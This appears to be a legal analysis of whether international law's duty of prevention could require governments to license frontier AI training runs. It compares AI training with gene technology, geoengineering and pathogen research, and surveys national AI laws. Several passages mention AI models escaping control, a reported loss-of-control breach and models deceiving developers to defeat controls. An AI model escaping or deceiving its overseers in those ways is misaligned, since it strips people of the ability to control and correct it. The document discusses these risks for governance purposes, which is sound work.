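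The Cartagena Protocol, which the Convention's parties adopted in 2000, added a procedure called advance informed agreement. It applies before a country first imports a particular living modified organism, such as seed for planting, for release into its environment. The exporter or its government must notify the importing government in writing and describe the risks. The importing government has 90 days to acknowledge the notice and 270 days from receiving it to decide. It can approve the import, attach conditions, refuse, or ask for more information and time.

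Under the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, a country can refuse to import a genetically modified organism even when the scientific evidence is uncertain, and its silence does not count as consent. Under the Prevention Articles, however, a neighbour that has not replied within six months can no longer hold up the decision. The Protocol applies a lighter procedure, based on a shared database, to modified crops shipped as food or animal feed.

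The Protocol treats laboratories more leniently. "Contained use" means work inside a facility under specific measures that effectively limit the organisms' contact with the outside world. An organism imported for contained use does not need advance informed agreement if the work meets the importing country's standards. A government also does not have to ask its neighbours before allowing an experiment in a sealed laboratory within its own territory.

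Each party must take appropriate measures to prevent modified organisms from crossing a border unintentionally, for instance by requiring a risk assessment before the first release. If a government learns of a release that may cross a border and is likely to do significant harm, it must notify the states at risk and consult them immediately, but those states have no say before then.

The United States has joined neither the Convention nor the Protocol, while China has joined both. American exporters still have to follow the import rules of countries that are parties, so the system affects them without their government's consent. Import rules for AI models would affect exporters in the same way, but would not give a country a say in training abroad.

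#### What the liability negotiators did with the Commission's texts

The Protocol left open who should pay for damage. In January 2006 the secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity sent the experts negotiating this question its *Compilation of Relevant Documents from the Work of the International Law Commission* (2006). The *Compilation* contained the Prevention Articles, the Commission's rules on state responsibility and an early draft of its principles on allocating loss. The secretariat supplied these "for the information of participants", so the negotiators had the Articles but may not have relied on them.

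The Nagoya–Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol of 2010, in force since 2018, requires operators to respond to damage from living modified organisms, for example by containing it or restoring what was lost. An operator can be anyone in direct or indirect control of the organism, and domestic law may count the developer as one. The damage must be "significant" and measurable or otherwise observable, a threshold similar to the one in the Commission's commentary on harm. One article preserves the general law on "the responsibility of States for internationally wrongful acts", which is also the title of another Commission text.

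These similarities suggest that the negotiators drew on the Commission's work, but "significant" was already a common threshold in environmental treaties. They did not adopt the Articles' licensing and notification procedures, perhaps because the Cartagena Protocol already had its own. They borrowed most clearly from the rules on state responsibility, which apply after a state has broken some other rule.

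Governments are still adding to this system. The October 2025 congress of the International Union for Conservation of Nature, whose members include governments and campaign groups, rejected a moratorium on genetic interventions in natural ecosystems. News Ghana's *IUCN Adopts Science-Based Policy on Synthetic Biology for Conservation* also reports Kenyan biologist Dorington Ogoyi's view that no single treaty fully regulates synthetic biology. A year later the Convention's parties met in Yerevan and adopted further decisions on synthetic biology and on assessing the risks of modified organisms, according to Down To Earth's *Yerevan Pathway*.

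### Geoengineering

Geoengineering means deliberately altering the climate on a large scale. One form is solar radiation modification, in which aircraft might spray particles into the stratosphere to reflect sunlight. Another is ocean fertilization, in which ships would add iron to the sea so that plankton absorbed more carbon dioxide.

In decision X/33 of 2010, the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity invited governments to ensure that no climate-related geoengineering that may affect biodiversity takes place until there is an adequate scientific basis for it and proper consideration of the risks. They exempted small-scale research in a controlled setting, but only if scientists need the data and have thoroughly assessed the environmental effects beforehand.

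The campaign organisation ETC Group calls the 2010 decision a moratorium in *CBD reinforces geoengineering moratorium* (2024), and reports that the parties went further in 2024 by urging one another to implement it. *Reflecting on Solar Geoengineering and Biodiversity* (Hassan, 2024) describes it as a precautionary approach that discourages large-scale geoengineering. Hassan's wording is closer to the decision's legal effect, because the text only invites governments to consider guidance.

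Guidance can still lead to binding national rules. After an American start-up released balloons carrying sulphur dioxide in Baja California, Mexico announced in January 2023 that it would ban solar geoengineering experiments, citing the moratorium. But Mexico could have regulated its own territory without any international decision.

#### A permit system that is not in force

A treaty on dumping at sea comes closest to international prior authorization. In 2008 the parties to the London Convention and its stricter successor, the London Protocol, agreed that ocean fertilization should be allowed only for legitimate scientific research. Scientists had carried out about a dozen small trials by then. The agreement was not binding, and in 2012 a company put about 100 tonnes of an iron compound into the Pacific off Canada.

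The London Protocol's parties adopted an amendment the next year. Under it, governments must not allow anyone to place matter in the sea for a listed kind of geoengineering unless the list provides for a permit. So far, the list contains only ocean fertilization, which a government may permit only if it has assessed the project as legitimate research. The parties can add other techniques.

The amendment is not in force. It needs acceptance by two-thirds of the Protocol's fifty-odd parties, and by 2025 only a handful had accepted it. If it takes effect, it will bind only the states that accept it. Governments agreed on a precise permit rule for a technology that few wanted to use, but they have been slow to accept the rule. An equivalent rule for AI would affect a much more valuable industry.

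#### The Commission's own guidelines

In 2021 the Commission addressed geoengineering in its guidelines on protecting the atmosphere. Guideline 7 provides that large-scale modification of the atmosphere "should" be conducted with prudence and caution, subject to applicable international law, including the rules on impact assessment. It does not mention a licence or a waiting period.

The guidelines are not binding, and the Commission did not use them to class geoengineering as ultrahazardous. Its Special Rapporteur had noted the risks of spraying particles into the stratosphere but took no position on that classification, according to Sulyok (2025), in *Can International Law Limit Our Technological Imagination?*. An advocate of applying the Articles to AI might have hoped for more, because the Commission recommended only caution even though it had twenty years of hindsight on the Articles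 and geoengineering would plainly affect the whole planet.

#### Three ways to read the duty of prevention

Sulyok asks how far the customary duty of prevention already limits solar radiation modification, and sets out three readings of that duty. Lawyers had applied the no-harm rule to the technology since at least 2011, but she thinks people in policy debates wrongly assume that states are free to develop it until they sign a treaty.

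On the strictest reading of international law, states must give up technologies that are incompatible with it, and at a minimum must not deploy them while transboundary harm remains possible. A middle reading allows the technology if developers meet legal safeguards such as assessment, transparency and caution. The weakest reading treats international law as a way of managing side effects, so a state may go ahead if it takes some care to reduce the damage and deals with any harm that follows.

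She rejects the weakest reading because the duty concerns the risk of harm as well as harm that has already happened. She also cites the *Bosnian Genocide* case, in which the International Court of Justice held that a state cannot satisfy a duty to prevent something while actively taking part in it. This argument applies more strongly to a government that sprays particles itself than to one that permits a private training run.

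The strictest reading requires certainty that no harm will occur. This is a much higher standard than that of the Articles, which assume that the activity is lawful and let the State of origin minimize a risk that it cannot eliminate. One of Sulyok's precedents for a ban is the European Union's AI Act, which forbids certain uses of AI outright. The Act shows that legislators can impose such a limit, but not that customary international law already contains it.

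The middle reading fits the Articles and the Court's judgments best. In 2015 the Court held that Costa Rica had breached its duty to assess the border road's environmental impact, although Nicaragua had not proved that the road caused significant harm. Sulyok writes that no court has yet found a breach of the forward-looking part of the duty of prevention where no harm had occurred, but that is too pessimistic if procedural breaches count.

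Stratospheric geoengineering and AI training also differ in how certain the harm is. Particles in the stratosphere might alter rainfall in other countries even if everything went to plan, so harm is arguably inevitable. A training run may harm nobody, which would make a ban based on certain harm much harder to justify for AI.

Sulyok's argument about treaties does apply to frontier AI training. States cannot use a treaty among themselves to remove duties they owe to states that have not agreed to it. If the United States and China owed Brazil a duty of care over frontier training, they could not cancel it by signing a permissive agreement with each other.

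She leaves open whether research requires the same care as deployment. In practice, several outdoor tests ended without a court or foreign government having to invoke the duty of prevention. British researchers cancelled one because of a conflict of interest, and Harvard University dropped another after stakeholders disagreed about how to govern it.

### Research that makes pathogens more dangerous

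In 2011 two teams reported altering the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed over half of the people known to have caught it, but did not spread easily between people. The US government had funded both teams, and the dispute over their work led to most of the American oversight that followed.

A 2012 US policy required extra review of seven kinds of experiment on fifteen listed pathogens and toxins. In 2014, after accidents in government laboratories, the government paused new funding for experiments expected to make influenza and two coronaviruses more dangerous. In 2017, it replaced the pause with case-by-case review. A broader policy followed in 2024, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to suspend or end funding for the riskiest work.

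The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) now bars federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function research". It defines this as work that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes and could have significant negative consequences for society. The outcomes include making an agent more transmissible, changing which species it infects and recreating an extinct agent. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, the policy moves from a mainly list-based system to a test of risk that could apply to any biological agent. The Commission preferred general tests to a list for much the same reason.

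Work that might produce one of those outcomes can get federal money only after an independent review body recommends it, which should normally happen within 90 days. Researchers must keep reassessing the work after it starts. If it may meet the definition of dangerous research, they must stop at once and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its grants and be barred from new ones for up to five years.

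The threshold for "potential" is more precise than anything in the Articles. Experts must see a non-trivial likelihood of the outcome, which excludes results that are "technically possible, but highly unlikely". The threshold applies to what the experiment produces, such as a more transmissible virus, not to whether an epidemic follows. An AI regulator could similarly ask whether a training run was likely to give a model a dangerous ability before estimating the chance of a disaster. But a regulator who ignored every unlikely ability would miss some of the low-probability, disastrous risks that the Articles cover.

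The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, thinks the new rules are so vague that they could prove too loose or too strict in practice. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, expects them to deter all sorts of infectious-disease research. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports both views and adds that about half of the 40 projects suspended in 2025 concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports a concern that restricting carefully regulated work could leave countries less prepared for outbreaks.

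#### A ban on funding, and a British licence

The U.S. policy on high-risk life sciences research prohibits only federal funding of that research. The NIH director called it the first explicit prohibition on such research, according to NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). Institutions with no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to adopt similar oversight, and the U.S. Government acknowledged that stopping all such research would require a statute. The law firm Jones Day (2026) still described private research as a matter for further action in November.

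Some American rules bind private laboratories. Anyone who wants to hold a pathogen on the government's list of dangerous pathogens must register, and a few experiments on listed pathogens, such as making one resistant to an important drug, need prior approval. A private laboratory working on an unlisted virus could fall outside these rules.

Britain controls the activity regardless of who funds it. Its regulations on the contained use of genetically modified organisms require a laboratory to assess the risk of work with modified micro-organisms and assign the work to one of four classes. Work in the two highest classes cannot begin until the regulator consents. The regulations cover only genetically modified organisms, so a laboratory that made a virus more transmissible just by passing it from animal to animal would come under other health and safety law.

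The British system is much closer to Article 6 of the Prevention Articles, which requires authorization for private as well as public activities. The American funding rules would not satisfy Article 6 by themselves. Grant conditions would be even less effective for AI, because private companies pay for most frontier training runs.

#### No treaty requires permission

No global treaty appears to require a government to license peaceful pathogen research or to obtain another state's consent for it. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans making or keeping biological agents in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification, and leaves legitimate research to national law. The International Health Regulations require a government to report an event that may be an international health emergency, by which time an outbreak may have begun. UN Security Council Resolution 1540 (2004)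 requires all states to stop private groups from acquiring biological weapons and to control related materials, but does not create a permit system for research.

The Cartagena Protocol comes closest to covering laboratory accidents. Its definition of a living organism includes viruses, so it covers a genetically modified flu virus. Work on the virus in a secure laboratory is contained use, which does not need a neighbouring state's consent. The duty to notify and consult applies once the laboratory has released the virus.

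Research on mirror organisms, which is now on the American list, resembles frontier AI more than the other listed research does, because the hazard does not yet exist. These organisms would be built from mirror images of the molecules in natural life. Nobody has made one, but some scientists fear that natural immune systems and predators could not control it. The July 2026 policy bars federal funding for creating them. Scientists disagree about whether a ban is premature, and Huxiu reports that no government had yet legislated against the research. The American decision at least shows that a government can act on a theoretical danger without an accident or a finished product to test.

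### When the danger is information

The H5N1 dispute was also about whether to publish the results. In December 2011 an American advisory board, which had no power to censor the papers, recommended that the journals leave out details that would let others repeat the experiments. Supporters of full publication answered that health agencies needed to know which mutations to watch for in wild birds.

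Participants at a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 favoured publishing the papers in full after a delay, partly because nobody had a workable way to give the withheld details only to those who needed them. The American board then changed its advice after the researchers revised their papers, and both were published that year.

The Dutch government used export controls instead. It told Ron Fouchier, who led one of the teams and worked in Rotterdam, that he needed an export licence to send his manuscript to the American journal *Science*. He applied under protest and got the licence. A Dutch court ruled in 2013 that he had needed one and that the exemption for basic scientific research did not apply. An appeal court set the judgment aside in 2015 on procedural grounds, so the case left no settled precedent.

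A manuscript and a file of model weights cannot infect anyone, but either might give somebody abroad a dangerous ability, and neither can be recalled after publication. The Dutch government treated the paper as an export of controlled technology and required permission for the transfer, rather than classing the writing as a hazardous activity. States could likewise require a licence to export weights, but it would come after training and would do nothing about a model that escaped during training.

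The July 2026 policy is milder on publication and only suggests that journals consider stricter review for papers on potentially dangerous work. It also exempts purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents, unless the work involves a country, institution or person that the government has listed as a concern. The exemption ends when someone proposes to make the designed agent in a laboratory.

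Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that a group of agencies will monitor the overlap between biology and AI. A sceptic can cite this as an example of a government treating the laboratory, not the computer, as the source of the hazard. This is limited evidence, because the policy governs biology grants and was not a decision about how to treat frontier AI developers.

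### How the comparison applies to AI training

| Technology | Who first classed it as hazardous | Evidence at that point | Stage controlled | Prior permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gene technology | Biologists, in 1974 | Plausible accidents, none observed | Laboratory, field test, release and export | National permits; the importing state's consent before the first shipment for release |
| Geoengineering | Treaty parties, from 2008 | Climate and ocean models, small sea trials | Larger field tests and deployment | A permit for ocean fertilization research, under an amendment not yet in force |
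| Pathogen research | American advisers and some scientists, from 2011 | Ferret experiments, laboratory accidents | Research, mainly at the funding stage in the US | Review for some US grants; British consent for the riskiest modified organisms |
| Frontier AI training | Developers and some researchers | Tests on earlier models, incidents in 2026 | Mostly internal use and release, under company rules | No treaty requires it |

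The comparison with frontier training is strongest on how much evidence is needed before taking precautions. In all three fields, scientists or governments took precautions before anyone could reliably quantify the risk. A government that declined to act on frontier training merely because it had no accident statistics would be requiring more evidence than NIH did in 1976.

The gene technology precedent is less helpful for judging when rules can later be relaxed. NIH could relax its rules because laboratories had repeated similar experiments many times without the feared accidents. Each frontier model is meant to do things the last one could not, so a good record with earlier models is weaker evidence about the next.

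Modified bacteria, stratospheric particles and viruses also act physically, so they meet the physical-consequences requirement on either the strict or the looser reading. None of the three therefore helps an advocate show that AI training meets it, which is the hardest step. The disputes over information are closer to the AI case, but the Dutch government responded to them by requiring an export licence.

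These examples also pose a difficulty for an advocate who relies on them, because the international rules are strictest on release and export and allow for research. The Cartagena Protocol exempts contained use from advance consent, the 2010 decision allows small controlled studies, and the London amendment allows permits for legitimate research. On this pattern, training in a secure sandbox would count as contained use, and publishing the weights would count as release. The United States would have to warn other states if a model escaped from the Texas run but would not have to consult them before training began, which is less than the Articles would require if they applied.

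However, the research exemptions do not cover every training run. Contained use requires measures that effectively limit contact with the outside world. A run would not meet that condition if the model could reach the open internet or if the operator knew that the sandbox leaked. The exemption for geoengineering research covers small studies, while a frontier run is one of the largest computations anyone has attempted and produces a model that its developer may use immediately. A government following these precedents could reasonably treat a well-isolated run as contained research and a run connected to live systems as closer to a field test.

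In all three fields, governments made special rules for the details. Customary law supplied a general duty to prevent harm, which the biodiversity treaty restates, but states had to negotiate the 270-day period, the right to refuse an import and the conditions for an ocean permit. The restrictions on pathogen research came from national law and funding rules. A sceptic can conclude that governments do not think the general duty alone requires a licence for a new technology. An advocate can still argue that the duty requires an assessment and a warning, since the special rules supplement it.

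## What national AI laws show about states' views

Several governments now have rules aimed at the most capable AI models. Someone arguing that the Prevention Articles cover frontier training could cite these rules as evidence that states regard it as hazardous and that they accept a legal duty to other states to control it. The rules support the first claim much better than the second.

### When a national law counts towards custom

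Custom requires a general practice that states accept as law, and the International Law Commission's *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* (2018) call for separate evidence of the practice and of its acceptance as law. The practice must be widespread, representative and consistent.

A national AI law is state practice, but a parliament may pass one because voters are worried or because it wants customers to trust local companies. The Commission treats such reasons as extralegal, and practice based only on them does not create customary international law.

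The Commission described national legislation as "most often the product of political choices", but said it may be valuable evidence that a state accepts a rule as law, particularly if the legislature has specified that the legislation gives effect to customary international law. Practice is also stronger evidence when it burdens the state or goes against its interests. A law that made domestic developers delay a training run to protect foreigners would therefore be much better evidence than one that protects the legislature's own voters.

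A national law could also matter without creating customary international law, because the International Law Commission left states free to specify which activities the articles cover in legislation "regulating such activities and implementing obligations of prevention". But a law that regulates AI for purely domestic reasons does not clearly implement such an obligation, and one state's choice would not bind another. No state appears to have specified AI as a covered activity in this way.

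### The rules as of December 2026

The laws impose four kinds of duty. **Notification** means telling the developer's own government or regulator about a model or a company. (In the Articles, notification means a government's warning to other governments, which none of these laws requires.) **Transparency** means publishing safety plans and test results. An **audit** is a check by an outsider. A **licence** is permission the developer needs before going ahead.

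| Measure | Trigger | Stage | Main duties | Sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | "Systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Notice once the developer knows a model will cross the threshold; other duties mainly from release | Notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce risks, report serious incidents | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
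| California SB 53 | Above 10²⁶ operations; revenue above $500 million for most duties | Release and internal use | Publish a safety framework and risk summaries; report incidents within 15 days | Up to $1 million per violation |
| California SB 813 (a bill) | The developer's choice | Mainly release | Certification by a private body | None; certification would have helped the developer in court |
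| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in SB 53 | Mainly release | Similar to SB 53; incidents within 72 hours; registration every two years | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027, audits from 2028) | As in SB 53 | Filing before development; other duties at release and during internal use | Similar to New York's, with yearly filing and a yearly independent audit | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
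| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10²⁶ operations, with further criteria, under a decree | The system's whole life | Assess and reduce risks, monitor incidents, send the results to the ministry | Up to 30 million won (about $20,000), after a grace period |
| China's generative AI rules | Public services able to influence opinion | Public launch | Security assessment and filing with the regulator | Warnings, correction orders, suspension of the service |
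| US order of October 2023 (revoked January 2025) | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Planned and current training | Report plans, security measures and test results to the government | None of its own; it relied on an existing defence statute |
| US order of June 2026 | Models the government designates as "covered" | Up to 30 days before release | Voluntary early access for the government | None |
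| White House accord of September 2026 | A company's signature | Company management | Internal controls, an outside auditor, a board committee | None |

Llama 3.1 405B was trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, almost four times the European threshold but well below the American and Korean ones. The Texas run, at 5 × 10²⁶, exceeds them all.

The three American state laws share a template of definitions, thresholds and structural requirements, according to *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. California's SB 53, the model for that template, was a less strict successor to SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. A California State Assembly analysis called SB 53 "a very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

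Illinois went further and became the first American state to require independent audits, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) treats this as a move from transparency to verification. The auditor checks whether the company has complied with the Act and assesses its internal controls, but does not decide whether a model is safe enough to train or release.

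California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI developers who applied, and early versions gave certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. The bill does not appear to have become law. Even if it had, voluntary certification would be poor evidence that California thought developers had a duty to be certified.

### Whether any state requires permission to train

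No state appears to require a government licence before a frontier training run, although several rules reach the period before or during training.

Under the EU AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the computing threshold or learning that a model will cross it. Companies reserve computing power long in advance, so the notice may be due before training ends, but the developer can train the model without waiting for an answer. The Commission can later demand that a company restrict a model or withdraw it from the market, a power over release rather than training. A company that trains a model but never puts it on the European market could escape these duties altogether.

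The wording of the Illinois law looks more like a licensing requirement. Under the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (the text one chamber sent to the other), no large developer may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) confirms that the final law requires developers to file the statement from January 2027.

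The statement covers the company's identity, offices, owners and contacts. It does not have to describe the planned model or its dangers, and the bill gives the agency no power to refuse a complete filing because a training run seems risky. The requirement is more like registering a business than getting a permit for a factory.

The penalty for not filing is also small. If the company moved the 58-day Texas run to Illinois and never filed, the daily penalty of $1,000 would come to $58,000. At an assumed price of $2 an hour per chip, the computing would cost

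100,000 × 1,390 × $2 = $278 million,

so the penalty would add about 0.02 percent.

China comes closest to licensing the release of AI systems. Its 2023 rules require a security assessment and a filing for public generative AI services that could influence opinion, and in practice companies wait for the regulator to accept the filing before they launch. The assessment mainly covers content, such as political material, discrimination and false information. The rules exempt research and development not offered to the public in China, so they do not require a licence for training.

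Since December 2023, Chinese rules on research ethics have required an ethics committee to approve certain research before it begins. A second group of experts must also review some projects, including the development of models able to mobilise public opinion. This requirement could plausibly apply to large language models. But the first committee usually belongs to the institution doing the research, and the rules waive the second review where another state approval already covers ethics. The rules therefore require prior permission for some AI research, but they do not create a licensing system for frontier training runs, and the criteria for review have little to do with harms such as epidemics or damage to power grids.

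President Biden's 2023 executive order came closest to covering the training run itself. It required companies to tell the federal government about planned and current training, and to report computing clusters capable of at least 10²⁰ operations a second. The Texas cluster would have reached that level. The government would have known about the run early enough to ask questions, but the company would not have needed the government's consent. SB 1047 would not have required a permit either, but before training began, a company would have needed a written safety plan and the ability to shut the model down.

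A US rule of January 2025 would have required an export licence to send the weights of the most powerful unpublished models to many countries. In May, two days before companies had to comply, President Trump's administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule. The rule's main purpose was to keep advanced technology from rivals. As in the Dutch bird flu case, the control would have applied only to transferring the weights.

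### References to harm abroad

None of these measures appears to mention the duty of prevention, so an advocate has to look for signs that lawmakers had foreign victims in mind.

California's statute offers the most useful evidence. *California SB 53* (2025), as reproduced in AGORA, defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must have helped with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. The victims need not be Californians, so sixty deaths in Portugal would count. The risk may come from the model's "development" or "storage" as well as its use.

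The California legislature also found that collective safety will depend partly on developers taking due care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". This is close to the Articles' principle that more dangerous activities require more care. But the findings concern care by developers, not states, and don't mention other countries or international law. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025) presents the law as a way to boost innovation and protect public safety.

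The rules on who receives information show the domestic focus more clearly. California's officials may pass incident reports to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies. The Illinois bill has much the same list, and neither list includes foreign governments, even those whose citizens the incident has harmed.

SB 53 was already in force at the time of the Medicare breach in June 2026. Under the AGORA text, however, loss of control is a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to defeat the developer's controls can also qualify, but only if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. On the published facts, the breach probably met neither condition. Even if it had, OpenAI would have had to report it only to an office in Sacramento, which would have had no duty under SB 53 to tell Australia.

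Other laws also mainly protect people at home. The EU AI Act requires developers to reduce systemic risks "at Union level", including risks from developing models. South Korea applies its law to conduct abroad that affects its market or users. China's rules aim to protect national security, the public interest and citizens' rights. A state trying to meet a duty to its neighbours would be at least as concerned about harm its companies might cause abroad as about harm at home.

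The EU is a partial exception, because its AI Act covers 27 countries and so protects people in Portugal from a French developer. The International Law Commission accepts that the practice of an organisation such as the EU can count towards customary law where its members have given it the relevant powers. But EU members act under treaties with one another, and following a treaty does not by itself show that a state believes it has a customary duty. The Act is even weaker evidence of what France believes it owes countries outside the EU, such as Brazil.

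Governments have referred more directly to international risk in political statements. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the EU recognised that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, whether deliberate or accidental. They described many AI risks as inherently international and called for cooperation. In a 2023 executive order, President Biden told officials to work with allies on "cross-border and global" AI risks to critical infrastructure. In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted an American-sponsored resolution on safe and trustworthy AI without a vote.

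These statements help show that governments saw the danger as crossing borders, but not that any government thought it would break the law by failing to control its developers. States also cooperate on earthquakes and asteroids, which nobody has a duty to prevent. No government seems to have told the UN that the duty of prevention applies to frontier training.

### American statements against licensing

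President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 is the most obvious difficulty for the argument that states accept a duty to license. The order addresses the cybersecurity risks of frontier models but expressly disclaims any intent to create a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting regime for developing them (Davis Wright Tremaine 2026). A sceptic could also cite the International Law Commission's view that a state's practice may lose its effect as support for a rule if the state declares at the same time that the rule does not exist.

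The order's disclaimer about licensing concerns only its effect in American law. A president can decline to create a licensing system without taking a position on what the United States owes other countries. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* reports that Trump had pulled an earlier version amid concerns that it could hurt American competitiveness. That motive is political and reveals little about his government's legal views. In 2022, an American delegate described the Articles as non-binding standards, which is better evidence of the American legal position because the delegate was speaking about international law.

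At the UN Security Council in September 2025, the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios rejected centralised control and global governance of AI by international bodies. A government can oppose an international regulator and still accept that it must not let its companies harm people abroad. But anyone arguing that a customary rule exists needs positive evidence that states accept it, and ambiguous statements do not provide that. The Commission concludes that the rule does not exist unless both practice and acceptance can be established.

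The June order might lead to something closer to authorization. Ropes & Gray (2026) describes it as voluntary in form, but with classified benchmarks run by the National Security Agency and a government-managed review before release. If companies came to treat the review as unavoidable, other states could cite it as a practice of official clearance. The secret parts would not count toward custom, because conduct contributes to custom only if other states know of it.

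Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. The accord has no legal force. Under the 2018 conclusions, a company's conduct is not state practice. The president's part in the accord is state conduct, but the accord leaves companies free to ignore its safeguards, so the government is not treating them as legal obligations.

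### How much the laws of American states weigh

The laws of California and Illinois form part of American practice, even though neither is a state under international law. The International Law Commission treats the conduct of a country's territorial units as the country's own, but usually gives more weight to the central government's practice. It also accepts that a country's practice may count for less in forming customary international law if its organs act inconsistently.

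The US federal government and some US states clearly disagree on AI regulation. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws. California's legislature wrote SB 53 to give way to any federal law that pre-empted it. Because the federal government is trying to remove such state laws, an advocate can hardly present them as the legal view of the United States.

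US state laws are more useful as evidence of which precautions are feasible. If a customary duty of prevention already covers frontier training, the United States must use the means reasonably available to it. The federal government could hardly argue that collecting risk summaries or requiring audits is impractical when California already collects such summaries and Illinois will soon require audits. This argument does not depend on why the state legislatures passed these laws.

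### Evidence of a hazard without a duty to license

These laws give an advocate reasonable evidence that governments regard frontier models as dangerous. California and Illinois statutes include mass death, cyberattacks and loss of control in their definitions, and European law requires developers to reduce systemic risks that arise during development. Due diligence depends on what a state knew or should have known, and a government whose officials receive risk assessments of these models would find it hard to deny that it knew of the general danger.

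A sceptic can fairly object that defining a risk in law does not establish that it exists. SB 53 requires developers to assess whether their models pose a catastrophic risk, but the legislature did not declare that every model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations does. It found only "concern" that advanced systems "could" have capabilities that pose such a risk. A compute threshold determines which companies must meet the paperwork requirements, and compute predicts danger imperfectly. The laws therefore support the general claim that frontier AI could cause a disaster, but the risk of a particular training run needs separate evidence.

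The evidence of a customary duty to license training is very weak. The governments that have come closest to requiring licences acted at different stages and for different reasons. In the *Fisheries* case of 1951, the International Court of Justice refused to treat a ten-mile limit for bays as a general rule because some states used it and others did not. A licensing rule has even less support, since no state has adopted one for frontier training.

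The small number of states is a lesser problem. Under the 2018 conclusions, the practice should include states that have had an opportunity to apply the rule and those that it particularly affects. Few countries host frontier developers, so a consistent practice in the United States, China and a handful of others could carry great weight, especially if the countries at risk accepted it as law. The practice could also be recent, although the Commission rejects "instant" custom. But the two most important hosts currently require no such licence, and one of them has said it does not intend to introduce one.

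A state can break a rule without disproving it. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court of Justice treated conduct inconsistent with an established rule as a breach, not as a sign of a new rule. This reasoning applies only if the rule already exists. The duty to assess a serious cross-border risk is well enough established, at least for environmental harm, that a government's failure to apply it to AI could be a breach. Whether custom requires prior authorization is still unsettled, so the absence of AI licences is evidence against such a requirement.

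The sceptic can also point out that no government seems to have objected to the United States letting companies train frontier models without a licence. Silence can be evidence that states consider a practice lawful, but only if they knew of it, had time to respond and had reason to do so. Companies often announce a training run only after it has finished, and many governments have only recently begun to take the danger seriously. Their silence is therefore weak evidence for now, though it will become stronger if they learn of dangerous runs and still do not object.

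The laws converge to some extent on risk assessment. The EU and South Korea require it directly, California requires large developers to describe and summarise their assessments, and New York and Illinois will do the same. Risk assessment is also the best-supported customary duty after prevention itself. But most of these assessments come before release or during internal use, whereas the Articles would require one before training, and the legislatures have not described them as owed to other countries. A future law would be much stronger evidence of *opinio juris* than any now in force if it stated that it implemented a duty to other countries, or if it required precautions that mainly protected people abroad.

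## What prior authorization would require of a training run

If the Articles cover the Texas run, the American government would have to decide whether the company may begin, base that decision on an assessment of possible harm abroad, and keep checking the run after it starts. Whether customary international law obliges the United States to license the run is a separate question.

### Permission under Article 6

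Authorization means permission from government authorities, as the International Law Commission explained, and each state may choose its form. The United States could license every run separately, or license a developer once and then approve each run. A filing rule like the one in Illinois would not be enough, because an agency that must accept every complete form isn't granting permission. A rule that lets a company start unless the government objects within, say, 60 days is harder to judge. Officials could refuse, but silence is a weak form of permission, and Article 7 requires a decision based on an assessment.

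A state has to look for hazardous activities on its territory, so it could not just wait for developers to apply for authorization. It would need developers, or the data centres that rent them chips, to report large training runs in advance.

Under Article 6, a company needs new permission for a major change to an approved activity if the change may increase the risk or alter its nature or scope. It also needs permission for a change that would turn a harmless activity into a hazardous one. Suppose a developer trains a model to translate repair manuals, with no tools and no outside connection, and then plans to train it further to find flaws in industrial control software. The developer needs permission before the second stage begins, even though it needed none for the first.

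Activities already under way when a state adopts the rules need permission too. The Commission accepted that operators might need time to comply, and left each state to decide whether the activity may continue in the meantime. The Commission assumed that a state refusing permission would stop the activity.

After the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in 1988, Britain barred operators from running an offshore oil installation unless the safety regulator had accepted a safety case for it, a structured argument that it was acceptably safe. Existing installations had about two and a half years to comply. The same grace period would be far too long for AI, because it would exempt every training run under way when the rules took effect. It would exempt several generations of models if a developer's whole series of runs counted as one existing activity.

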